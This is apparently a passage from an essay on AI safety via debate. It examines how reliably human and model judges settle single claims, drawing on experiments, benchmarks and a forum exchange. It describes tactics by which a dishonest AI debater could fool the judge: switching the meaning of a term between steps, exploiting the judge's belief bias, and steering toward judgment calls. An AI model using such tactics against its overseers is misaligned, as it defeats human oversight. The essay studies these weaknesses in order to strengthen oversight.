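Dai also doubted that many arguments would be robust. He imagined replacing the human with a *halting oracle*, a device that correctly reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one program, T, stops. The questions that bear on T are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer and stay well within his allowance. Alice can win only if she can prove the result without the oracle. The analogy depends on Bob choosing which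 answers to overwrite after he has seen the question. Dai asked Irving to confirm this, and it is true in the version with Cliff.

The same thing could happen with the 99 papers. If μ covers a million questions and ε is 1%, Bob may overwrite 10,000 answers, about a hundred times as many as he needs to reject all 99 papers.

Irving replied only to the question about measurement. He first suggested giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and seeing how often their answers differ from the usual ones. This would give a rough estimate of ε if the developer also knew μ, which Irving admitted is hard. This comparison would find the mistakes that extra effort corrects, but not those the experts share with everyone else.

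Irving's second suggestion was that the developer raise ε until the system stopped making progress on some useful task, such as safety research, and then lower it a little. He said this option "isn't amazing" but expected that developers would have to set many safety parameters this way. This method doesn't measure human error. If people are wrong more often than the chosen ε allows, an honest Bob can no longer correct every mistake, and Alice may win with a false claim.

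Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. Irving's assumption ties each mistake to a question, but a debater might also cause mistakes by the way it argues.

### Spreading the risk over many answers

Robustness can also make the second debater unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider a single AI system that claims to have carried out a long computation using many human judgments. They call the computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of those judgments would not change its result. They count only the judgments that the computation uses, which rules out Bob's trick of hiding every relevant question inside a small fraction of a much larger set.

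Robustness lets a verifier check only a sample of the answers. If the AI has to falsify more than 1% of the answers to change the result, 300 random checks will expose at least one false answer about 95% of the time, whether the computation used ten thousand answers or ten million. In Chen and colleagues' protocols, the number of questions the human must answer grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) relies on the same restriction to robust computations.

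The method fails for an argument like the clinic's. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by other researchers that no efficient protocol with a single AI can cover every computation of this kind. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues think that many natural tasks could become robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They argue that a result that changes when a few human answers change isn't very meaningful, since people make mistakes.

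That may be true of an opinion survey, but it is less persuasive for a safety inspection, where one expired licence decides the result. As in doubly-efficient debate, the spot checks can show that the AI misreported a human judgment, but not that the judgment was wrong.

### An error bound for every round

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop the assumption that human answers define the truth. They allow for human error and work out how much reliability a review needs. In their setting, which is simpler than debate, one AI makes a claim, and a person asks it for details and checks them.

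In the running example, an AI has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer splits this claim into a list of requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. In each round, the organizer picks a requirement at random and checks the schedule against the original records. The organizer rejects the claim if a single check fails.

The analysis needs two numbers for each round. The first, *q*, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. With 100 requirements, a schedule with one conflict passes 99% of random checks, so *q* is 0.99. The second, *c*, is a lower limit on the chance that the person carries out the check correctly. Together they limit the chance that a false claim survives the round to

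1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

If *c* is 0.9, this comes to 0.991. The organizer keeps checking until the product of these limits falls below a chosen level, such as 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim then stays below that level, however the AI adapts its answers. Getting below 5% on this schedule takes more than 300 passed checks, but they allow the organizer only 20 rounds.

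Long reviews also endanger true claims, because the organizer could misread something at every extra check. To get a lower bound on the probability that a true claim passes, Zhang and colleagues multiply together, for every round, the probability that the AI answers adequately and the probability that the person checks the answer correctly. If the AI always answers adequately but the organizer is right on only 90% of the checks, the bound is practically zero after more than 300 rounds. By the same formulas, the organizer would have to get about 99.96% of the checks right to guarantee that a sound schedule passes 90% of the time.

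A check that catches errors more often needs fewer repetitions. Zhang and colleagues also consider a person who checks the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. A randomized test exposes a wrong product at least half the time and takes much less work than repeating the multiplication. They aim to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and to reject a right one at most 10% of the time. Under their assumptions about human effort and attention, five of these tests meet both targets. One full recalculation misses the first target because its limit on accepting a wrong product is 6.2%.

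However, the person must carry out each of the five small tests correctly about 98.9% of the time, whereas a single full recalculation would need to be correct 95% of the time. Splitting the work therefore helps only if the small tests are easy enough for the person to reach that higher reliability. Debate relies on a similar assumption when it breaks a large claim into small ones.

The organizer needs so many checks because the requirements are chosen at random rather than by the AI. In a debate, the opponent identifies the weak point, so one check may be enough. The judge then has to be reliable on the claims a capable opponent would choose.

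Zhang and colleagues are similarly strict about their own two bounds, which must hold after any exchange the AI might steer the person into, including one in which its answers are accurate but hard to check. They write that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks "is not evidence for such a bound".

Zhang and colleagues' simulations with AI models show that a judge's average reliability on one set of questions can be a poor guide to its reliability on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions, and a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged it and decided whether to accept the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones unchanged. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku was judging whole answers, not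 single checks, but a developer who had tested it only on GPQA Diamond would have badly misjudged its reliability on Humanity's Last Exam. The simulations involved no people, so Zhang and colleagues still had no measured value of *c* for a human judge.

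## Can people and models settle single claims in practice?

Most debate experiments score only the judge's verdict on the whole question, so they can't show how often a judge gets a single claim right. An early exception is *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) by Ought, a research organisation that studied how to break thinking into small pieces. Participants judged one step of an argument without seeing the rest.

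### One step at a time

Ought's arguments were about film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert was at least 90% confident that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then built a claim tree, with subclaims to support the main claim and short quotations to support each subclaim. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined each step.

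Each judge saw a single step. At the bottom of the tree, the judge read the quotations from both sides and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. At the top, the judge assumed all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely that made the main claim. At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates and rejected the main claim if any step fell below a threshold.

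The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. When judges saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. With full trees of subclaims and quotations, which Ought called depth 2, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Its precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, was 0.91, and its recall, the share of true claims accepted, was 0.42. It classified 69% of all the claims correctly.

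Ought chose the threshold and the way of combining estimates after seeing the data, and three other settings did worse.

| Estimate used for each step | Needed to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (best fit) | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

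Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

The 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments on average, so under the best setting a claim passed only if almost no judge thought any of its steps was very weak. Ought needed such a strict rule because its judges were trusting. Their estimates for the same step on the same evidence varied widely, but the average was above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false. The high precision came from the most sceptical person in each group, and a debate with one judge would not have that protection.

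Ought also examined why nine false claims got through under a more lenient setting. In eight of the nine, judges overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence, and in eight, a step was too complex. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims did not connect the excitement to the politics, and the judges missed the gap. The opposing expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, which cannot show that something is missing.

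Another false claim was that a film featured "a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate. A reader of the whole review would have seen this, but the opposing expert could quote only 200 characters to show it. The judges' mistake was reasonable given what they saw. Ought proposed letting opponents make their own claims as well as quote the review.

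In Ought's experiment, people judged every step, and the opponent could not choose one step and explain what was wrong with it, as they would in a debate. An honest opponent who could do this might have caught the missing evidence, while a dishonest one could have looked for true steps that judges tended to doubt. The trees were also small, and Ought's own employees wrote them. The experiment did not show that smaller steps help, either. Trees with quotations but no subclaims reached an accuracy of 0.65, and Ought could not say whether the difference from 0.69 was real.

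### Physics debates that would not narrow

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes trials with real opponents that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The researchers wanted rules under which the honest debater would win almost every time. Their target was for judges to pick the right answer in more than 90% of debates, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

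The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding more than calculation. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. A good question had one clearly right answer that the debaters could reliably find and that intelligent judges often missed. Several promising questions turned out to be unsuitable because, when the team tried to build the dishonest case, it was quite reasonable.

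At first, the debaters wrote whatever they liked in statements of up to 350 characters, and crowd workers judged the transcripts. The crowd workers tended to rush, so the team switched to able, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The debates still did not work reliably, because the dishonest debater could avoid committing to a definite claim. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked another question. Debates like this never reached a small claim, so their failure is weak evidence about whether the judge could have settled one.

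Barnes and colleagues then changed the rules so that each debate had to end on a narrow claim. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and object to the other's claims. If a debater disputes an objection, the next round is about that objection alone. The debate ends when no disputed objections remain or it reaches its maximum depth. The judge then decides who is right in the final round, and the winner of that round wins the debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue.

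The final claims then turned out to be ambiguous. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't imply that the water spills. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one chose the meaning that made that step true. With only 250 characters for an argument, honest debaters could not reliably explain the switch to the judge.

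To stop this, the team introduced *cross-examination*. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which step the debater would attack. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills, and the opponent can no longer change the meaning. Since nobody can copy a human debater, the players approximated the rule by going back and replaying the debate when an answer surprised the other side.

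Cross-examination seemed to help in practice, though Barnes and colleagues gave examples rather than win rates. Their trials come close to the setting debate is meant for, because a person was trying to win with a false answer and could steer the debate. But the trials don't provide an error rate for the judge's verdict on the final claim. The team next encountered obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the faulty step.

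### Words the judge does not know

The judges in these trials knew what ice and water are, but Irving and colleagues worried about debates that use unfamiliar terms. Their example comes from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but one of them, Alice, denies that the free functor is unique.

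A judge who has never heard of a functor can still rule against the debater, because the judge needs to follow only the form of the argument. If there is only one forgetful functor, it has only one left adjoint, and the free functor is that left adjoint, then there is only one free functor.

However, this works only if every word keeps its meaning from one line to the next. Mathematicians call left adjoints unique when any two are equivalent, even if not identical. If Alice used "unique" in the stricter sense when she denied the conclusion, she could be right, and a judge from outside the field would not notice the change. The same problem arose in the iceberg example, with much simpler words.

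Irving and colleagues also imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can take in only three at a time. In theory, such a judge is good enough, but they suspected that real people working this way might make more mistakes. Ought's judges, who each saw only one step, did miss things that the whole review would have made clear.

### Finding the wrong step in a solution

Researchers have built tests in which a model must find the wrong step in a written mathematical solution. Experts must mark the wrong steps first, so the tests also provide evidence about how well people agree on where the errors are.

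*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 AI-written solutions to math problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad level. The model under test must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues asked only for the earliest because it is debatable whether the steps after an error count as correct. For example, if a solution wrongly finds that *x* is 2, the next line may be valid algebra applied to the wrong number.

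The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and could see a correct solution to each problem. Three of them checked each solution, and if they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more annotators until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 66.7% of those to grade-school problems and 47.8% of those in the hardest set. For solutions without a mistake, the figures were 95.9% and 80.1%.

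A debate judge has an easier task in one respect, because the opponent has already pointed to the disputed step. The annotators had to search the whole solution, and they might have disagreed less if they had been asked about a single step. But they were experts and had a correct solution to consult, which a debate judge usually would not have, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the verdict on a leaf claim. Three leading models of the time produced 200 solutions to recent competition problems, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps. The models under test then marked each step right or wrong. Their score was *balanced accuracy*, the average of their success rates on right steps and on wrong steps. Random guessing would score 50%.

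GPT-5 did best, with 86.5%. It scored only 70.6% when it had to name the first error directly, but 76.7% when Pandit and colleagues took the first error from its marks on every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5% to 66.1% with the same change. This is mildly encouraging for debate, which also makes the judge look closely at a particular step, though the results for weaker models were mixed.

The weaker models approved nearly everything. Judging by its scores, Llama 3.3 70B passed about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Another model, Seed-OSS-36B, overlooked missing evidence, as Ought's judges had, when it accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one value.

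Better models made fewer of these mistakes, but still too many for a judge whose opponent chooses which step it checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores imply that it passed about a fifth of the wrong steps. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the errors may also become harder to catch. Pandit and colleagues found that the checkers caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than those of the two stronger models, so an error rate measured with current debaters may be too low for future ones.

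Majority voting did not help much either. Pandit and colleagues asked a small model, gpt-oss-20B, for up to 16 quick verdicts on each step and took the most common one. This was hardly better than a single verdict, probably because the quick verdicts tended to share the same errors. Giving the model longer to think improved its score considerably.

The errors in *Hard2Verify* arose naturally as models tried to solve the problems. The checkers saw the entire solution, whereas a debate judge may see only one branch of the argument. A high score would therefore show that a model can judge ordinary mistakes when it sees the whole solution, but not that it can judge correctly when an opponent knows its weaknesses.

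Newer work uses the same kind of task. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends the search for the earliest error to physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and logic. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses *ProcessBench* and reports that step labels remain particularly important for training a model to find errors. A model trained on automatically generated labels did very poorly. *LSR-Ben* and *ProcessBench* both use fixed solutions, so the checker never faces an opponent who can change tactics.

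### Errors written to deceive

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) came closer to an adversarial test with *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of flawed arguments they built for research on debate and other forms of scalable oversight. They scored the ability to tell a flawed solution from a sound one separately from the ability to name the flaw. A judge who can do only the first may reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and that success may not carry over to harder questions.

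*FindTheFlaws* (2025) includes flawed solutions to difficult science questions. An AI model drafted them, and experts, most of whom had doctorates, revised the drafts to make the errors subtler. According to the paper's extended version, the experts aimed to fool non-experts, even those with time to search the internet and check the calculations. The best model scored 0.80 out of 1 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones. The model that was best at identifying the first error did so in 69% of the flawed solutions.

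These errors resemble a dishonest debater's because the experts designed them to escape notice. But the experts wrote them for non-experts in general, whereas a trained debater could tailor its errors to one judge and adapt during the debate. The checkers also had no honest opponent to show them where to look. Recchia and colleagues warn that models trained in debate might make different kinds of errors from those in their collection.

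The models sometimes did better than people. On medical questions chosen to be hard for an earlier AI model, a single clinician named the flaw in 34% of the flawed answers, while the best model did so in 80%. A panel of clinicians might have done better.

The hardest task used arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program by faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, compared with a human baseline of 26%. Recchia and colleagues suspect that some of these faults may be ambiguous, so that even skilled programmers would describe them differently. There is also some uncertainty in all these figures because an AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same fault.

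Experts judged single claims most directly in CELS, one part of the collection. They read arguments written by AI models and marked every sentence that seemed untrue, illogical or misleading. Three lawyers reviewed each legal argument, and two reviewers read each argument about surgery or Lojban, a constructed language with formal grammatical rules.

| Subject | Sentences | Nobody objected | One reviewer objected | Two or more objected |
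|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 268 | 119 | 45 | 104 |
| Evidence law | 254 | 104 | 58 | 92 |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 528 | 308 | 1,102 |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 1,306 | 479 | 598 |

The two surgery reviewers disagreed about 20% of all the sentences. The total includes many sentences that neither reviewer objected to, and these would never reach the judge in a debate. Of the 1,077 surgery sentences that at least one reviewer objected to, the reviewers disagreed about 44%. In Lojban, the corresponding figure was 22%.

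Some of this disagreement may have arisen because a reviewer missed a problem. That reviewer might have accepted the objection if a colleague had explained it, as a debater would. The extended version doesn't report whether the reviewers changed their minds after seeing each other's objections, so it can't show how many of the disputes debate would settle.

### Agreeing on what the claim is

Before a judge can settle a leaf claim, the debaters have to state it exactly. Researchers who fact-check AI-generated text face the same problem when they split the text into *atomic claims*, each of which states a single fact.

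People can often agree on how to split a text into single claims. In *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026), annotators reached 92% agreement when they split accounts about health into atomic claims. In *VISTA* (2025), annotators listed the claims in an AI assistant's replies, and their lists overlapped by 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The two annotators in *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) had more trouble, disagreeing over how finely to split sentences containing "and" or "if" and whether each piece should repeat the conditions it depended on. A missing condition can change the verdict. For example, "the clinic can open on Monday if the doctor's licence is valid" may be true when "the clinic can open on Monday" is false. A debater who controls the wording of the last claim could leave out the condition that makes it true.

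People can agree on where a claim begins and ends but disagree on whether it is true. The annotators in *VISTA* also compared their verdicts with older labels for the same conversations. They marked 52 replies as unverifiable that had not been labeled that way before. Of these, 34 contained factual claims that the evidence contradicted or did not support, and the other 18 were mostly opinions or expressions of uncertainty. The older labels often assessed opinions for factual correctness.

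In *FECT* (2025), two annotators judged whether AI-generated claims interpreting customer-service conversations were factual. The paper measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Without guidance, their kappa was only 0.28, partly because they had different ideas of what "factual" meant. It rose to 0.58 after they were told to break each claim into parts and separate the concrete parts from the subjective ones. Nobody had chosen these claims for being hard to judge, whereas a dishonest debater would look for the ones on which the annotators still disagreed.

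## What happens when the last claim is a judgment call?

The annotators in *FECT* agreed more often once they separated the concrete parts of a claim from the subjective ones. A debate can end on a subjective part, which the judge can't check by looking up a record or repeating a calculation.

Suppose a hospital asks whether it should offer a new migraine drug. Alice says it should and Bob says it should not. Depending on what Bob challenges, the debate could end on any of these claims:

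- **A vague term:** "The risk of liver damage is small." Both debaters accept that the drug harms one patient in 2,000. They disagree about whether that counts as small.
- **A value comparison:** "Drowsiness is an acceptable side effect." They agree on how many patients become drowsy and how many migraines the drug prevents, but not on whether the trade is worth making.
- **A weighing of evidence:** "On balance, the studies support the drug." They agree on what each study found, but not on how much each one should count.

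Single-step verifiability requires the judge to decide the last claim correctly even when it is a judgment call, so the claim must have a correct verdict. The standard of correctness determines what that verdict could be and what it would mean for the honest debater.

| The correct verdict is | The honest debater is | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the judge decides | Whoever wins | Complete, but only by definition |
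| What the judge would decide after long reflection | The one who defends that considered view | Exists only if a short debate moves the judge towards that view |
| A fact that does not depend on the judge | The one who defends the fact | Exists only if judges lean towards the fact |
| Nothing | Neither | Undefined |

### Which standard fits which claim?

Suppose the last claim in a debate is that a risk is small. People who speak the same language agree that one in ten million is small and one in three is not, so an honest debater can expect to win in clear cases like these. But people who understand the word equally well may disagree about one in 2,000. There may be no correct verdict in that case, and the debaters' phrasing may decide the outcome. A debater who would lose on a clear case therefore has a reason to look for a borderline one.

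Alice can often avoid this by replacing the word with a number. The judge can check "fewer than one patient in 1,000" against the trial data, which restores the honest debater's advantage. But the hospital still has to decide whether that risk is low enough, so the dispute may turn into a comparison of values.

If a patient is choosing only for himself, the correct answer about drowsiness may depend only on his own preference. Even then, his first reaction could mislead him. He may dislike the idea of feeling drowsy until Alice reminds him that he already spends two days a month in bed with a migraine. It seems fairer to judge the answer by what he would decide after thinking it over. Alice has an advantage under that standard if her reminder brings him closer to that decision, but Bob could draw him away from it with a vivid story about a driver who fell asleep.

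A hospital's judge decides for other people, and two thoughtful judges might still disagree after years of reflection. If the correct verdict is the one the judge would reach after such reflection, it would then depend on which judge the developer had appointed. If there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, both judges could be wrong.

Irving and colleagues thought someone could easily believe that debate can tell cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether debaters could talk people out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. To find out, they suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias, and measuring how the bias changes as debates grow from one step to two or three. This requires a way to recognise bias without knowing the right answer, such as checking whether people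 answer differently when the same choice is described as lives saved and as lives lost.

The claim about the studies is more like an ordinary factual claim. Some ways of weighing evidence are plainly mistaken, such as counting a trial twice because two journals reported it. So there can be a correct verdict on the studies whatever the judge thinks. That verdict may still not match how well the drug works, because good studies can give misleading results by chance. The honest debater's advantage shrinks where careful experts would disagree, for instance about how much to discount a small trial. If judges share a bad habit, such as trusting whichever study is newest, the honest debater can even be at a disadvantage.

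### When judges split 60 to 40

Suppose that after hearing the debate about the studies, 60% of a large pool of judges would side with Alice and 40% with Bob. If the developer picks one judge at random, Alice wins 60% of the time. A majority vote raises her chances.

| Judges on the panel | Alice wins | Bob wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

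The calculation doesn't depend on whether Alice is honest. A larger panel more reliably picks the side that most of the pool prefers, whether or not that side is right. Voting strengthens Alice's advantage when she is honest, but when Bob is the honest one, moving from one judge to eleven cuts his chances of winning from 40% to 25%.

Voting still makes sense if the pool's opinion is the standard of correctness, as it may be for a word like "small". But if no verdict is correct, a panel of 101 will still return the same answer almost every time, which makes the question look settled. A model trained on the panel's verdicts would learn to argue for the popular answer, with less variation in the verdicts to show that anyone disagreed.

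The developer should therefore keep the individual votes. It can also ask judges for their opinion after each statement, as Irving and colleagues proposed for debates that fail to converge. If every new statement changes the judge's mind, even near the end, the debate is not working. But a judge whose opinion never changes may have decided before the debate began.

### Belief bias

Judges may also favor one side because of belief bias. For example, a judge who thinks herbal medicines are harmless may accept a poor argument for that conclusion and reject a good one against it.

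Suppose Alice opens a debate with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob's reply may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Because the debate follows a single line of argument, the debaters may never return to defend that premise.

Besides voting, training judges and finding out which questions people judge badly, Irving and colleagues proposed two remedies that draw on psychology research:

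- **Give better judges more weight.** Developers could find them by comparing their verdicts with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote, or by testing them separately. Stanovich and West had partly predicted people's belief bias from their cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Torrens found less of it in people who were good at thinking of alternative versions of an argument's premises.
- **Change the instructions or the setting.** Kahan reported that people could score higher on science tests when the instructions directed them to what is known rather than what they believe. Studies of time pressure gave conflicting results. Goel and Vartanian found, rather surprisingly, that strong negative emotions reduced belief bias.

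These remedies are most promising when logic or evidence determines the right answer. A test can show whether someone recognises a valid argument despite disliking its conclusion, but no similar test shows whether someone gives drowsiness the right weight. Choosing judges by how often they agree with the majority could also make things worse by favouring people who share the majority's bias. UK AISI still lists how to weight people's responses as an open problem in its research agenda.

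The debaters would also learn to influence the judge's belief bias. Irving and colleagues expected this to help if reducing the bias is easier than amplifying it, and to hurt otherwise. They did not know which is easier.

A judge's existing beliefs can also be useful, because some of them are true. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods succeed, and concluded that the human evaluators had probably benefited from knowing things the models did not. As models improve, people will know fewer things that the models don't, but their biases may remain.

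### Asking which answer is better

In the 2018 theory, the judge reads a statement and returns "true" or "false". Many claims in ordinary language do not fit either answer well. In their 2019 trials, Barnes and colleagues instead asked at the end of the debate whether a claim together with an objection to it is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone.

Suppose Alice claims that the risk of liver damage is small, and Bob objects that it is one in 200 for patients over 70. The judge can compare the claim with the objection, which is often easier than deciding whether "small" is true. If Bob's figure is right, he wins, because a hospital with many elderly patients is clearly better off knowing it.

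The judge learns from the rules that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and make true claims. A debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that they lied or misled. The judge may also accept anything both sides agree on. Barnes and colleagues thought looking for signs of a lie was much easier than weighing the overall strength of two cases.

"AI safety via debate" acknowledges that both debaters might lie in practice. Its argument needs only that the judge prefer an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, which makes honesty the best strategy. What the judge does when both debaters lie would not change this, although the paper does not fully work out the effects on training.

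Even under these rules, two debaters can disagree about a judgment call, such as one about drowsiness, without either saying anything false. A judge who looks for a liar will not find one and has to compare the strength of the two cases instead.

Accuracy and helpfulness can also conflict. Suppose Bob objects that one of the 2,000 patients in a trial had the wrong age on her form. Adding this makes the account slightly more accurate, but it doesn't affect whether to offer the drug. If the judge rewards every accurate correction, Bob can win against a good answer by being pedantic. If the judge ignores corrections that don't matter, deciding which ones matter is another judgment call.

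The comparison also weakens the induction that protects the honest debater. A false claim that depends on all its subclaims must have at least one false subclaim, but a worse answer need not have a part that looks worse by itself. For example, a patient may accept drowsiness or dizziness alone, but not both at once. Bob can object to the combination, because the rules allow objections to an argument's overall structure, but the judge then has to assess the combination instead of one small claim.

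The 2019 trials provide little evidence about how often this happens, because each physics puzzle had one clearly right answer. A judge who found the comparative question easier in those debates could still struggle with it in the hospital case.

### Many lines of evidence, one path

The patient's two side effects illustrate a concern that Irving and colleagues raised in 2018. Many judgments depend on several lines of evidence together, but a debate examines only one.

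"AI safety via debate" proposes having one debater summarise the evidence and letting the other challenge any part of the summary. Suppose each of ten studies gets a score for how strongly it supports the drug, and the overall verdict is the sum. If Alice reports a total of 12 and the true total is 7, at least one of her ten scores is too high. Bob picks a study with an inflated score, and the debate can focus on it. The prime-counting debate uses the same reasoning.

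Irving and colleagues said that judging a single consideration by itself works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they were unsure whether it gives the right result in general. A laboratory study that explains how a drug acts may make a small trial of the drug more convincing, though neither means much alone. The trial then has no fixed score, so a judge who looks only at the trial may give it too little weight. Correlated evidence causes a similar problem.

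*AI safety via debate* considers arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case. If one debater, Bob, could win by attacking any weak piece, he could defeat every such argument. The paper proposes that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it. If Bob's opponent, Alice, says she is 60% confident that a small trial is sound, Bob gains nothing by showing that it might not be.

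If Bob says 40%, the judge must choose between two estimates, as in the physics debates, and the trial report won't show which is right. Irving and colleagues noted that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and they wanted experiments before anyone relied on such debates.

Irving and colleagues also worried that a good argument might require a way of reasoning that the judge does not know. Someone who has never learned to reason with probabilities may be unable to combine the ten studies correctly, even if Alice presents them honestly. A very capable system might depend on methods that no person has learned. It would first have to convince the judge that those methods are sound, and they thought this might be impossible.

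### Are philosophical questions a problem for debate?

In the comments on UK AISI's safety case sketch, Wei Dai argued that debate could present human judges, or the models that simulate them, with questions unlike any they have met. He wrote that people can handle such questions by doing philosophy, but that this tends to be very slow and may be hard for AI systems to learn. A person without enough time may give a confused answer, and a debater might find a strange input that manipulates the judge.

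Dai also thinks human philosophy is path-dependent, meaning that where people end up depends partly on which ideas they accept first. Once they accept a bad argument, it can be hard to talk them out of it. He pointed to the split between analytic and continental philosophy, and to academic philosophers who disagree confidently and rarely change one another's minds. He hoped people would still make progress if left to themselves, but doubted that this process could withstand much outside pressure.

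The standard of long reflection has a problem if the order of the arguments determines the judge's considered view. There may then be several such views, and a debater could steer the judge to whichever one suits the debater.

Geoffrey Irving, who now works on debate at UK AISI, broadly agreed with the concern about unfamiliar questions but was more optimistic. He suggested developers could formalise part of a subject. People would check the definitions and rules using judgments they can make reliably, and the system would use proofs or code for more of the work. He conceded that this could be difficult in philosophy.

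Dai replied that nobody can quickly become confident that a philosophical formalisation is right. He pointed to decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and Solomonoff induction (a mathematical ideal of learning from data), which both looked good at first but turned out to have flaws. Irving saw them as more like Newtonian physics, which is wrong at very high speeds but reliable across a huge range of ordinary problems.

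Dai imagined a debate system that used Newtonian physics to answer every physics question. He said this could be disastrous, especially with adversaries around. Physicists can describe where Newton's theory works, but philosophers have no formal way to do this for their own theories.

Irving thought people would have some idea of their theory's limits even without a better theory, since physicists noticed problems with Newtonian mechanics long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. Debaters could argue that a question lies beyond those limits, and the system would decline to answer it. This would make the system less capable than one that used the better theory, and Irving accepted that the approach depends on that loss being tolerable. It might not be tolerable in a contest between AI systems where the better theory gives a decisive edge.

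Another participant in the thread objected that Dai was mixing up questions whose true answers are hard to find with questions that have no true answer. The first kind can cause trouble for debate, but will probably appear in technical subjects before philosophy. The participant put ethics and decision theory in the second kind, where people can only examine their intuitions and decide what they want. Humanity could waste much of the future's value by deliberating badly about these questions, but the participant called this "totally orthogonal" to making debate work.

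That is a good reply when the main question is ethical, because there is no true answer for debate to miss. It is less convincing when a technical question depends on a value comparison. Whether to offer a drug sounds like a medical question, but Bob can steer the debate to how much drowsiness matters. The judge will still pick a winner, and training will still reward the tactics that won. The allowance for human error in Irving's protocol, ε, doesn't help, because an error rate has no meaning where there is no right answer.

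### Judgment calls in safety research

To avoid this trouble, UK AISI's sketch covers only research questions about AI and excludes value judgments. But its debaters still argue over whether an action is "the right next action" for a research question and whether a paper is informative. Even without questions about values, the debates involve many vague terms and evidence that has to be weighed.

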